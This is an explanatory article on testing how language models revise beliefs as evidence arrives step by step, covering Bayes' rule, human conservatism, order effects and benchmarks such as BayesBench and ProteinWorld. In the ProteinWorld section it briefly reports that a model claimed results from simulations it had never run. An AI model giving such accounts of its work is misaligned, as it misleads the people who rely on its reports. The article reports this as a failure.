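# Testing whether language models revise their answers correctly as evidence arrives step by step

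## What the test measures, and the ideas behind it

A sequential-evidence test examines how a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, revises its answer as evidence arrives. The tester asks one question, reveals the evidence a piece at a time, and records the model's answer and confidence after each piece. The tester then compares these with what the evidence justified at that point. Most benchmarks supply all the information at once and score only the final answer. Much of the method comes from psychology experiments of the 1960s on how people revise their opinions. The test suits any question where facts arrive in stages, such as a diagnosis that starts with symptoms and ends with laboratory results, or a question in quiz bowl, a trivia contest whose clues run from obscure to easy.

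One bag of poker chips is 70% red and 30% blue, and another is 30% red and 70% blue. Someone tosses a coin to pick a bag, then draws twelve chips from it, returning each chip before drawing the next. The chips come out red, blue, red, red, blue, red, red, blue, red, red, blue, red. The question is whether they came from the mostly red bag. The table gives the justified answer at five points in the sequence, next to the answers of two invented models. "Belief" here means the probability that a model gives to an answer, as measured by a stated method, and implies nothing about inner mental states.

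| Chips drawn | Red | Blue | Justified belief in the mostly red bag | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| 12 | 8 | 4 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Both models end on the mostly red bag with almost the same confidence, so they would score the same on a test of final answers. But Model A revised its belief as the chips were drawn, while Model B jumped to 0.95 on the first chip and then barely changed. If the first chip had been blue, Model B might well have ended on the wrong bag with the same confidence. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) adapted the chip task for seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, and also concluded that final-turn accuracy can miss faulty revision on earlier turns.

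### Odds, likelihood ratios and weight of evidence

At each step, a tester scores the model against the justified beliefs in the table, which are called reference beliefs. For the chips, these come from Bayes' rule, the mathematical rule for revising a probability given new information. Edwards (1966), in *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems*, defined a probability as a number between zero and one that represents how strongly a somewhat idealised person believes a statement. He also explained it in terms of money. Someone whose probability for a statement is 0.70 would pay 70 cents now for a reliable promise of a dollar if the statement proves true.

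The prior is the probability of an answer before a piece of evidence arrives, and the posterior is its probability afterward. In the chip problem the prior is 0.50, because a coin toss chose the bag. The first red chip raises the probability to 0.70. This posterior is then the prior for the second chip.

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability of an answer divided by the probability that it is wrong. A probability of 0.50 means odds of 1 to 1, and 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1. What a piece of evidence contributes is its likelihood ratio, that is, how many times more probable the evidence is if one answer is true than if the other is. A red chip has a probability of 0.7 from the mostly red bag and 0.3 from the other, so its likelihood ratio is 7/3, or about 2.33. For a blue chip the ratio is 3/7, or about 0.43. Then:

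new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The odds form of Bayes' rule can be derived from the usual form, P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E), where H is the hypothesis and E the evidence. Dividing this equation by the same equation for the rival hypothesis cancels P(E) and gives the odds form, so nobody has to work out how probable the evidence was overall.

Each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3, and each blue chip multiplies them by 3/7. With eight red chips and four blue, the blue chips cancel four of the red, which leaves (7/3)⁴, or about 29.6 to 1. Dividing the odds by the odds plus one gives the probability, 29.6/30.6, or about 0.967. Even a perfect reasoner would therefore name the wrong bag in about one of every thirty such cases, and a test scored only on whether the answer was right would count those as failures.

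Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition. The weight of a piece of evidence is how much it changes the logarithm of the odds. *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (Good, 1979) recounts how Alan Turing used this quantity in wartime codebreaking and named its unit the ban, after the town of Banbury, where the printed record sheets came from. A ban is a factor of ten in the odds, and a deciban is a tenth of a ban. A red chip carries 3.7 decibans in favour of the mostly red bag, a blue chip carries 3.7 against it, and all twelve draws total 14.7 decibans. Good put the smallest change that human intuition can notice at about one deciban or half of one. Starting from even odds, one deciban moves the probability from 0.50 to 0.56.

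Probabilities disguise the size of a revision, which is the main reason for using this scale. One red chip moves the justified belief from 0.50 to 0.70 at the start, a rise of twenty points. When red is already three chips ahead, another red chip moves it from 0.93 to 0.97, only four points, though the chip carries exactly the same weight. As Arbital's *Bayes' rule* explains, the logarithmic scale does not squeeze together the differences near zero and one. (Arbital counts in bits, where one bit doubles the odds. The choice of unit changes nothing else.)

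A justified revision can also lower belief in the true answer. Three in ten chips in the mostly red bag are blue, and drawing one should lower the model's belief that the chips come from that bag, even when they do. Turing observed that the expected weight of evidence in favour of a true hypothesis is never negative, and here it averages about 1.5 decibans a draw. Correct beliefs therefore move towards the right answer on average but sometimes move away from it, so a test should not penalise every move away.

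Calibration is a different property, measured over many answers. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. For example, about eighty of a hundred answers given at 0.80 confidence should be right. A well-calibrated model can still revise badly. Suppose a model answered 0.50 to the chip question after every draw, whatever the colour. It would be perfectly calibrated over many rounds, since the coin picks each bag half the time, but the chips would have had no effect on its answers. These tests therefore need a reference belief for each step as well as a tally of right and wrong answers.

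### The bookbag-and-poker-chip experiments

Psychologists gave people this problem in the 1960s. Participants watched chips being drawn from one of two bags with known mixtures and, after each draw, estimated the probability that the chips came from a particular bag. After eight red chips and four blue, people typically answer between 0.7 and 0.8, when the correct probability is 0.967.

The gap is larger than it looks. A single red chip justifies an answer of 0.7, and about 1.6 red chips would justify 0.8, but the draws contain four more red chips than blue. People were using between a quarter and two-fifths of the evidence. *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) uses the term conservatism for this tendency to move less from prior to posterior than Bayes' rule prescribes. In the paper's three experiments, the degree of conservatism did not depend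 on the prior and stayed constant as the amount of data grew, but it shrank when each chip carried less information. Testing with evidence of a single strength therefore gives an incomplete picture of how someone revises their answers.

Edwards (2013), in *Conservatism in human information processing*, an essay much older than its 2013 online edition, concluded that people change their opinions in an orderly way, usually in proportion to the Bayesian figure, but that the change is "insufficient in amount". As a rule of thumb, they need two to five observations to change their opinions as much as one observation should. He thought the main cause was probably misaggregation, meaning that people judge each observation accurately but fail to combine them properly. The obvious rival explanation is that they misjudge the individual observations.

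The 1966 work by Edwards supports misaggregation. People did a laboratory task with a calculable right answer under two procedures. In the first, they estimated only the likelihood ratio of each item of evidence, and a computer multiplied the ratios. In the second, they estimated the final odds themselves. The first procedure did far better and roughly matched the optimal calculation, sometimes giving slightly more extreme odds and sometimes less. If people had badly misread the individual items, the computer's multiplication could not have corrected their errors.

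Conservatism also appears in newer settings. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people judged the accuracy of a simulated AI system over repeated trials. They revised their estimates in the right direction, but at roughly half the Bayesian rate. Conservatism is not universal, however. In a recent experiment with balls drawn from urns, described below, people's answers were on average close to the correct ones. These findings give no reason to expect language models to share the human pattern, so a test has to allow for models revising too little or too much.

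### Early evidence, late evidence and when order matters

Conservatism concerns how much people revise. A separate line of research examines whether the position of a piece of evidence changes its influence. *Learning about causal relations that change over time* gives the standard definitions of two such effects. In a primacy effect, early evidence influences the final judgement more than late evidence does, and in a recency effect, late evidence has the stronger influence. In a familiar example of primacy, people like a stranger better when a description gives the good traits before the bad ones than when it gives the bad ones first.

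Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's belief-adjustment model, published in full in 1992, is meant to predict which effect will appear. In the model, a person starts from their current belief, the anchor, and adjusts it with each new piece of evidence. Because of a contrast effect, described in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993), a stronger belief falls more after negative evidence and rises less after positive evidence.

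Suppose belief runs from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.5. Each positive item closes half the remaining distance to 1, and each negative item halves the current belief. A positive item followed by a negative one moves the belief to 0.75 and then to 0.375. The reverse order moves it to 0.25 and then to 0.625. The later item has more influence in both cases, whereas under Bayes' rule two equal and opposite items would cancel and leave the belief at 0.5. If all the items point the same way, their order makes no difference, because each closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap. The model therefore predicts a recency effect for mixed evidence and no order effect for consistent evidence when people judge after every item.

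Primacy has other causes. If people judge only once, at the end of a short and simple series, the model predicts that they anchor on the first items and combine the rest into one adjustment. In a long series their attention flags, and later items influence them less. With complex material people tend to revise as they go even when nobody asks them to, which produces recency again. So asking for a judgement at every step, the defining feature of a sequential-evidence test, can itself change the order effect in people.

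Experiments support the central prediction. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reported recency with inconsistent evidence. The effect was larger when the conflicting items differed more in value, and it persisted after training meant to help people understand the task. The urn experiment mentioned above, from Sarnoff's *The Structure of Sequential Updating* (2025), qualifies this result. Participants saw four signals, each pointing to the right one of two states with a probability of 0.6 or 0.8. In the key sequences, three signals agreed and one conflicted, and Sarnoff varied the position of the conflicting signal. Most participants showed almost no order effect. For between a quarter and a third of them, final beliefs were 25 to 57 percentage points lower when the conflicting signal came last. Averaging over all participants would have suggested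 a mild recency effect in everyone, though few people showed one.

The standard behind such comparisons is order independence. Multiplication gives the same product in any order, so eight red and four blue chips justify a probability of 0.967 whether the reds come first, last or mixed in. The beliefs along the way will and should differ, but the final belief should be the same. This simple argument assumes that the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent, meaning that once the bag is known, knowing one draw doesn't help predict the next.

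Dependent evidence takes more care because the weight of each item depends on what came before it, although the total is the same in any order. Suppose two newspapers carry the same report and one copied it from the other. Whichever a reader sees first provides nearly all the evidence, and the other adds almost nothing.

Sometimes the order of the evidence carries information. Temperatures of 39, 38 and 37 degrees suggest that a patient is recovering, while the same readings in reverse suggest that the patient is getting worse. A correction makes sense only after the statement it corrects. If someone might have swapped the bags halfway through, the later chips should count more in judging which bag is in use now. *Order Effects in Bayesian Updates* uses a model to show that even a Bayesian's answers to survey questions can depend on their order, because reflecting on one question informs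 the answer to another that the respondent believes to be related. Before calling an order effect an error, a tester must make sure that the order carried no information.

Bayes' rule also implies what Sarnoff calls prior sufficiency, which means that when signals are independent, the current belief sums up everything relevant so far, and how the person arrived at it should not matter. Sarnoff checked this by giving the same people the same prior as a ready-made number. Beliefs built up through a sequence came out as much as 15 percentage points more extreme than beliefs revised from the given number. A test that judges each revision from the previous belief alone will therefore miss any remaining influence of the earlier history.

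### The faults that the tests look for

The most basic fault is revising by the wrong amount. After one red chip, belief should move from 0.50 to 0.70, a change of 3.7 decibans. A model that moves to 0.90 has overreacted, with a change of 9.5 decibans. A model that moves to 0.60 has underreacted, with a change less than half as large as the chip justified. In people, underreaction is called conservatism.

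Premature commitment means giving or fixing an answer before the evidence supports it to the required standard. Suppose the standard is a probability of 0.95. In the sequence at the start of this section, the justified belief first reaches that level on the tenth chip, when red is four ahead. Model B was already at 0.95 after one chip. Its answer proved right, but the commitment was still premature because, after one chip, the other bag still had a probability of 0.3.

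Over-reliance on early evidence is a primacy effect in a task where the order of the evidence carries no information, and a single run cannot establish it. Model B's flat line could come from giving the first chip too much weight because it came first, or from a strong leaning towards the mostly red bag before any chip appeared. To separate the two, the tester has to deal the same twelve chips again with the blue ones first. A model with a fixed leaning towards red would again end near 0.97, while one that gave its first chips too much weight would end much lower.

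## Writing questions whose correct belief can be calculated at every step

The chip problem is convenient because whoever sets it knows everything that matters: which bags are possible, how likely each one was at the start, and how strongly each colour counts for one bag or the other. Any question built on the same plan has a reference belief after every step. The tester proceeds in this order:

1. Fix the possible answers and their priors. The list must be complete, and exactly one answer on it must be true. (BeliefTrack, a benchmark that comes up later, also uses finite sets of possible answers.)
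2. Fix how probable each observation is under each answer.
3. Draw the evidence. Pick the true answer at random according to the priors, then draw observations with the probabilities that belong to that answer.
4. Calculate the posterior after every step. Multiply each answer's current probability by the probability of the new observation under that answer, then divide by the total so that the results add up to one.

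Suppose a water sample is equally likely to have come from a northern or a southern river, and five laboratory results arrive one at a time. The likelihood ratios of those results determine the justified belief after each one.

| Course | Likelihood ratios in favour of the northern river | Justified belief after each result |
|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.67, 0.80, 0.89, 0.94, 0.97 |
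| Misleading start | 1/4, 4, 4, 4, 2 | 0.20, 0.50, 0.80, 0.94, 0.97 |
| Late reversal | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 4, 64 | 0.33, 0.20, 0.11, 0.33, 0.97 |

In each row the ratios multiply to 32, so all three sequences justify the same final belief. A ratio of 64 could come from a result with a probability of 0.64 in the northern river and 0.01 in the southern one. Different probabilities can give the same ratio, and therefore the same posterior. For example, 0.8 against 0.4 and 0.02 against 0.01 both give a ratio of 2. Varying the probabilities is useful because a model might mistake a rare result for strong evidence.

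Choosing sequences by hand can distort measurements of calibration. In the late reversal, belief in the northern river is 0.11 after three results. Among randomly drawn sequences that reach this point, the northern river is the true source in one case out of nine. If the tester keeps only the sequences that later reverse, it is the true source nearly every time, and a model that correctly answers 0.11 will look badly calibrated. Comparing each answer with the calculated posterior still works, provided the model has no way of knowing about the selection. To measure calibration, it is safer to draw many sequences at random and keep both those where the early lead held and those where it collapsed.

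### A coin of unknown bias

The chips could come from only two bags. A coin whose probability of heads, θ, could be anything from 0 to 1 has infinitely many possible answers, but the calculation is still short. Start with a uniform prior, which treats every value of θ as equally likely. The probability of a particular sequence with h heads in t flips is θ^h × (1−θ)^(t−h), and under a uniform prior the posterior is proportional to this. The expected bias is the average of θ weighted by the posterior:

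E(θ) = ∫ θ^(h+1) (1−θ)^(t−h) dθ ÷ ∫ θ^h (1−θ)^(t−h) dθ

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. For whole numbers a and b, the integral of θ^a (1−θ)^b is a! b! / (a+b+1)!, so

E(θ) = [(h+1)! (t−h)! / (t+2)!] ÷ [h! (t−h)! / (t+1)!] = (1+h) / (2+t)

This is also the probability that the next flip lands heads, so the tester can simply ask for that probability. For the sequence heads, heads, tails, heads, heads, the reference is 0.50 before any flips, then 0.67, 0.75, 0.60, 0.67, and 0.71. A model that reported the share of heads so far would answer 1.00 after the first flip instead of 0.67.

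BayesBench, Samanta and colleagues' suite, uses this formula in the simplest of its four environments. The others cover film recommendation, judgments of blame in social conflicts, and medical triage. The Llama 3 models have 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and the Qwen 2.5 models have 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion. The probes are multiple-choice questions. Samanta and colleagues read the probabilities a model gives the answer letters, rotate the letters so that every answer has each letter once, and average the results. This cancels any constant preference for a particular letter.

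The coins landed heads with a probability of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Larger models followed the evidence better and sometimes matched the posterior, but they tended to give more extreme probabilities than the flips justified. Small models' accuracy depended on how many flips each message carried. Qwen 3B missed the reference by 26.4 percentage points on average when each message carried one flip, by 15.3 when each carried ten, and by 18.2 when a single message carried all hundred. Each prompt gave the running totals of heads and tails, so miscounting explains little of these errors.

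*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025), an earlier coin study, reported more favourable results. It tested small open models from the Gemma 2, Phi, Llama 3.1, Mistral and OLMoE families. Before seeing any flips, every model leaned towards heads across 50 wordings of the question. Stating the coin's bias barely helped the models without instruction training, which generally still gave heads a probability of 60 to 80%. Showing them flips worked better. Three flips brought Llama 3.1 8B noticeably closer to the true bias, though even a hundred did not close the gap. Size made little difference in the Pythia family, which ranged from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

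To follow revision step by step, Gupta and colleagues used a coin whose probability of heads was 0.75 for 50 flips and 0.25 for the next 50. Ordinary Bayesian updating did not fit the models' answers, so the researchers added a discount factor, γ. They multiplied the running counts of heads and tails by γ before adding each new flip. A γ of 1 gives ordinary updating. On the five-flip sequence above, a γ of 0.5 would give estimated probabilities of heads of 0.75, 0.88, 0.44, 0.72 and 0.86, which vary far more than the reference values.

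The best-fitting values of γ ran from 0.31 for Gemma 2 2B Instruct to 0.91 for Mistral 7B Instruct. Values were lower after instruction training for Gemma (0.49 to 0.31) and Llama 3.1 8B (0.88 to 0.47), but higher for Mistral (0.69 to 0.91). Gupta and colleagues call the discount slight, which is fair for 0.91 but not for 0.31. Over a long sequence, the discounted counts add up to 1/(1−γ), or about 11 flips' worth of evidence at 0.91 and less than one and a half at 0.31. Forgetting that much would be a serious error with a fixed coin. The coin in this trial did change, so some forgetting helped, and the results don't show how much the same models would forget with a fixed coin.

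They blame most of the remaining error on poor starting beliefs rather than faulty revision. That distinction matters for BayesBench too, because its main coin prompt described the coin only as having "an unknown bias". A uniform prior, which in effect counts one head and one tail before the first flip, is one reasonable reading of those words. Someone who has handled a lot of coins might expect most of them to be nearly fair, as if they had already seen ten heads and ten tails. After four heads in five flips, that person would correctly apply Bayes' rule and answer 14/25, or 0.56, but the uniform reference is 0.71, so the test would record an underreaction of 15 points. After 75 heads in 100 flips, the two answers are much closer, at 0.71 and 0.75, so the choice of prior affects scores most in the early steps.

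Both priors give 0.50 before any flips, so asking for the model's belief at that point does not reveal which one it is using. The priors differ in how much the flips change that number, which shows only in the revisions the test is supposed to judge. The simplest remedy is to state in the question that every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

### Inferring a type of user from ratings

A film recommender has to work out what sort of viewer someone is. Let π_k be the share of users who belong to type k, and φ_m,k(r) the probability that a user of type k gives film m the rating r. After t ratings, the probability that the user belongs to type k is

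P(k | r₁ … r_t) = π_k × φ_1,k(r₁) × … × φ_t,k(r_t) ÷ S

where S is the sum of the same product over all the types. To predict the rating of a new film, the tester weights each type's rating probabilities for that film by the probability of the type, then adds them up.

BayesBench has four types of user, which Samanta and colleagues derived from real ratings in the MovieLens dataset: fans of dark thrillers (12% of users), family films (18%), blockbusters (28%) and arthouse classics (42%). Suppose a user gives a musical two stars, and the probabilities of that rating from each type are 0.40, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.20 (invented figures). Multiplying each probability by the type's share of users gives 0.048, 0.009, 0.042 and 0.084. Dividing these by their sum, 0.183, gives posteriors of 0.26, 0.05, 0.23 and 0.46. The rating more than doubles the probability that the user is a thriller fan, but arthouse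 fan is still the most likely type.

With four answers, a single error figure needs a way of comparing whole distributions. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TVD = ½ × Σ |reference − model|

If the model gave probabilities of 0.10, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.70 here, the differences would be 0.16, 0, 0.08 and 0.24, and the distance would be 0.24. The distance is how much probability would have to move between answers to make the distributions match. It ranges from zero for a perfect match to one for no overlap.

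In the experiment, the models received 50 ratings from a new user one at a time, then had to identify the user's type and predict a rating for a film outside the sequence. The prompt gave each type's share of users and its average rating for each of the 50 films. Labels such as "Item 14" replaced the titles so that knowledge of real films could not help. The table gives the average distance from the reference for both questions, multiplied by 100.

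| Model | Distance on user type | Distance on predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| Llama 8B | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 51.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |
| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |

Each larger Qwen model gives a better distribution over types but a worse one over ratings. Samanta and colleagues conclude that models can infer hidden structure without reliably using it in later predictions. Including the model's own most likely type in the rating question reduced error for some models, but the gains were modest and uneven.

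That may be right, but total variation distance can also favour vague answers. Suppose the reference probabilities for one to five stars are 0.05, 0.10, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.25. An uninformed model that gives every rating 0.20 is at a distance of 0.25, while a model that puts all its probability on four stars, the most likely rating, is at 0.65. These are close to the lowest and highest rating distances in the table, so larger models could score worse just because they put more of their probability on a single rating. Such overconfidence is a fault, but a different one from failing to use the inferred type. In fact, the models' average error in stars generally fell or levelled off as ratings accumulated.

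The reference also had better information than the models, because it used each type's full distribution of ratings while the prompt gave only averages. A group averages three stars if every member gives three, or if half give one and half give five. A five-star rating is impossible in the first group and has a probability of one half in the second. Samanta and colleagues also left the film to be predicted off the lists so that models could not look up the answer, but the reference calculation depends on how each type rates that film. Even a perfect reasoner with the same prompt would have missed the reference, so some of the distance in both columns comes from missing information. A fair reference would use only what the prompt contains.

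### Inferring preferences from choices

A simulated user who follows a fixed rule removes much of this difficulty. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had models act as flight-booking assistants for five rounds. In each round, the model recommended one of three flights, which differed in departure time, duration, stops and price, and then learned which one the user wanted. Each simulated user gave each of these four features a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 and chose the flight with the highest weighted sum. Excluding the user with no preferences, this gives 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users.

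A combination of weights has a likelihood of one if it would have produced the user's choice, and zero otherwise. Each choice therefore rules out the combinations that don't fit, and under a uniform prior the remaining ones are equally probable. If 150 remain, each has a probability of 1/150. Qiu and colleagues compared the models with the "Bayesian Assistant", a program that does this calculation and recommends flights using the average weights of the remaining combinations. After every round, they tested each model on 100 new sets of flights.

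The Bayesian Assistant picked the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. The best language model, Llama 3 70B, went from 45% to 58%. Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 45% to 51% and GPT-4.1 Mini from 40% to 42%, while Gemma 2 9B stayed at 37%. People in the same role improved from 39% to 47%. Neither thirty rounds nor a prompt to think step by step made a meaningful difference to Gemma 2 9B.

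Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the smaller models in two ways. One version of each learned from conversations in which the assistant always recommended the right flight. The other imitated the Bayesian Assistant, including its wrong guesses in the early rounds. Imitation worked better for all three models. After five rounds, Gemma 2 9B reached 76%, against 61% when trained on the correct answers, Llama 3 8B reached 75% against 62%, and Qwen 2.5 7B reached 68% against 53%. The skill also carried over to tasks outside the training. Gemma rose from 37% to 66% on hotel recommendations and from 54% to 73% on shopping for real products.

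A correct recommendation is weaker evidence than a correct belief, since many beliefs lead to the same flight. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, therefore tested the trained Gemma models further. The version trained to imitate the Bayesian Assistant agreed with its recommendations 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on correct answers. Shuffling the first four rounds made no significant difference to either version, as Bayes' rule requires. Making one of the user's choices random had no significant effect, but making three random reduced agreement. Grading the models' errors required a calculated reference, in this case the Bayesian Assistant's ranking of the flights. When the imitating model was wrong, it gave an average of 52% to the Assistant's second choice and 17% to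 its last, compared with 48% and 26% for the other version.

The uniform prior is open to the same objection as in the coin task, because it assumes that as many users want expensive flights as cheap ones. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) reports that untrained models often fall back on assumptions such as everyone wanting the cheapest option. That is a decent guess about real travellers, and the untrained models did well from the start when 500 people took the user's role. But they did not improve over the rounds, and starting with a sensible prior does not justify failing to update it. The reference also fit real people imperfectly. Its all-or-nothing likelihood treats choices that contradict a person's stated preferences as impossible, but people sometimes made such choices. Models trained to imitate this reference, the Bayesian Assistant, outperformed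 it.

### Evidence that arrives in conversation

BayesBench's remaining environments use realistic material but have no calculated posterior. The social-judgment task uses 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. Samanta and colleagues split each post into ordered pieces and, after each piece, asked the model for the probability that the writer was at fault. In passive delivery, the model received the pieces in turn. In active delivery, a second model played the writer and worked each piece into a conversation, in a neutral, self-blaming or defensive tone.

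Active delivery made the models less likely to blame the writer, especially early on. The larger models corrected much of this as evidence accumulated. By the end, active delivery had increased the error on posts where readers blamed the writer and reduced it on the others. These effects mostly offset each other in the balanced average, which changed substantially only for Qwen 14B and 32B. The tone had no significant effect on that average. The results for posts where readers blamed the writer come from only 14 posts.

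In the triage task, the models assigned each of 100 cases to one of four levels of urgency. When a simulated patient reported symptoms accurately, conversation lowered the final probability that five of the seven models assigned to the correct level, by 5 to 17 percentage points. For Qwen 32B and Llama 70B, the difference was within the noise. Even with accurate reports, the models had trouble with the middle levels. Depending on the model, they classified 54 to 95% of "urgent" cases as emergencies. The models could often tell whether a patient was exaggerating or downplaying symptoms, and the strongest assigned a probability of about 0.80 to the patient's true reporting style, but they did not reliably adjust their urgency ratings to account for it.

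The deliveries differ in several ways at once. In the social task, the passive prompt asked the model to judge, while the active one asked it to hold a conversation, and the model's own replies became part of its later input. The simulated speakers also delivered some facts a turn or two away from their intended place, 3% of the time with Qwen and 15% with Llama. The results therefore show that the conversational setting as a whole matters, but not which of these differences is responsible.

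Without a posterior, a tester also can't determine which delivery produced the better belief halfway through. Readers blamed only 14 of the 100 writers, so an early lean towards innocence might be reasonable. The tester can use the forum's verdict and the triage label to check the last answer, but has no reference for checking the third answer.

### Putting the prior and the likelihoods in the question

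A tester can make the correct belief exactly calculable by putting every number it depends on in the prompt. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) did this with ProteinWorld, a set of five invented laboratories, each with eight fictional classes of protein and six experiments. The model receives the prior, the probabilities that link classes to measurements, and all the results so far, and returns a probability for each class. Because the names are invented, the model can draw on little outside knowledge. Each class was the true answer once in each laboratory, for 40 runs in all.

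Filbry and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5 32B (also in BayesBench), Phi-4, and three newer open models (Gemma 4 31B, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 35B). None was accurate when answering without reasoning first. The newer models often picked the most likely class but gave it too much or too little probability, and the weaker ones did no better than guessing. With reasoning switched on, the three newer models came close to the exact posterior regardless of how many experiments they had seen, and their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes. BayesBench used older models and had them answer with a single letter, so its results are weak evidence about models that can work through the calculation.

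The measure here was Kullback–Leibler divergence, which sums, over all the answers, the reference probability times the logarithm of its ratio to the model's probability. Unlike total variation distance, it rises sharply when a model rules out an answer too soon. If the reference still gives an answer 0.05 and the model gives it 0.025, that answer adds 0.03 to the total. If the model instead gives it one in a million, it adds 0.54, while the total variation distance grows by at most 0.025.

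A harder version of ProteinWorld has no formula for the posterior, so the reference posterior is estimated by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for simulation, but with reasoning alone it either made crude approximations or reported results from simulations it had never run. When it could execute Python code, it wrote a working simulation and its answers came close to the reference.

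Sometimes nobody can supply the likelihoods. For a game of twenty questions about animals, Filbry and colleagues built the reference from the model's own judgments of how well each answer fitted each animal, then checked whether the model's overall beliefs matched that reference. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. This method avoids imposing an outsider's assumptions, but a model with false beliefs, such as that whales are fish, could pass if it applied them consistently.

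## Turning real cases into ordered evidence

With a real case, the tester rarely knows how probable each fact would be under each answer, so they need a substitute for the calculated posterior. One is the point at which people answer the same question as the clues arrive. This shows how much evidence skilled people need, but not how confident anyone should be at a particular clue. Another is a crowd's forecast, which gives a probability at every date and so the size of every revision, although the crowd may be slow, wrong, or better informed than the model. A third is an expert answer key that lists the reasonable answers at each stage, given the facts so far. It seldom includes probabilities, so it can't be used to judge whether a confidence of 0.7 was too high.

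### Splitting a case

The raw material is usually a finished account, such as a case report or an exam question, which the tester has to take apart:

1. Cut the account into separate facts. Each piece should make sense alone, so names and dates replace "she" and "the next day".
2. Put the facts in order. If the account records when each fact became known, use that order. Otherwise, try several random orders.
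3. Mark the step at which the answer is determined, meaning the first step at which the facts so far leave only one possible answer.
4. Ask the question with no evidence at all.
5. Rejoin the pieces, ask again, and compare the result with the original account.

Two tests that later sections describe, MINT and the sharded conversations of Laban and colleagues, split existing questions in a similar way.

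In an invented case, Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev have the only keys to a laboratory freezer. One of them, acting alone, opened it in person on Monday night and forgot to close it. Who was it?

| Step | New fact | Who could still have done it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev |
| 1 | Ana was abroad all week | Ben, Chloe, Dev |
| 2 | Ben left the building at 20:00 on Monday and stayed away until morning | Ben, Chloe, Dev |
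| 3 | The freezer held 212 samples | Ben, Chloe, Dev |
| 4 | The door opened only once that night, at 21:10 | Chloe, Dev |
| 5 | Dev was at home from 19:00 on Monday until morning | Chloe |

The evidence doesn't determine the answer until step 5, so a model that is certain of Chloe at step 4 has committed too early, even though it is right. The number of samples should change nothing. Ben can be ruled out only by combining the time of the opening with the time he left, so a tester who looked at each fact separately would miss the step that clears him.

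The last column is exact, but it doesn't give exact probabilities. Ben's early departure already makes him a little less likely at step 2, by an amount that depends on when people tend to open freezers. In most real cases, the facts make answers less likely without ruling them out, so marking the deciding step takes judgement. It is sensible to have two people mark it separately and compare their results.

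The no-evidence question can reveal answers that the model already knows. If the tester shuffles the four names, a model should pick Chloe about a quarter of the time at step 0. With a published case, it might name the right answer immediately because the case was in its training data, or because the wording of the options hints at the answer. Its later answers would then be weak evidence of how it uses new facts. A good score at step 0 does not prove memorisation, because a model that guesses a common illness will often be right. The fair baseline is the score from always giving the most common answer. Memorisation is also possible when the step 0 score is poor, since one odd detail in the first fact may be enough to identify a famous case. Changing names, places and dates makes that less likely.

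The model's confidence at step 0 is also worth recording, since the first revision starts from there. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) describes an experiment in which Kim and colleagues compared models' stated confidence on science questions with and without evidence.

Testing a model on the rejoined pieces separates the effect of cutting up an account from the effect of delivering it gradually. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 cases correctly from the original accounts, 80 from the rejoined pieces, and 70 when the pieces arrive one at a time. Cutting then lowered the score by ten cases, perhaps because it shortened "Ben left before the door opened" to "Ben left", and gradual delivery lowered it by another ten.

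Splitting a case report into steps, however carefully, does not remove hindsight. The writer knew how the case ended, and probably left out false leads and described the early findings in words that suit the answer.

### Quiz bowl

Quiz bowl questions come already ordered. A moderator reads several sentences of clues about one answer, starting with the most obscure, and players may buzz in to interrupt as soon as they think they know it. *Quizbowl* (Rodriguez, Feng and colleagues, 2019) gives an example that begins with an opera's librettist, who played a character asking for a glass of wine at the premiere. It ends by asking for the Mozart opera "titled for an enchanted woodwind instrument". A player needs to know a lot about *The Magic Flute* to answer after the first sentence, but only a little about Mozart to answer after the last.

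Researchers like the format because it records when people answered, and because almost everyone can answer by the end. In the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, by contrast, players must wait for the end of the clue, so who buzzes first depends partly on reflexes.

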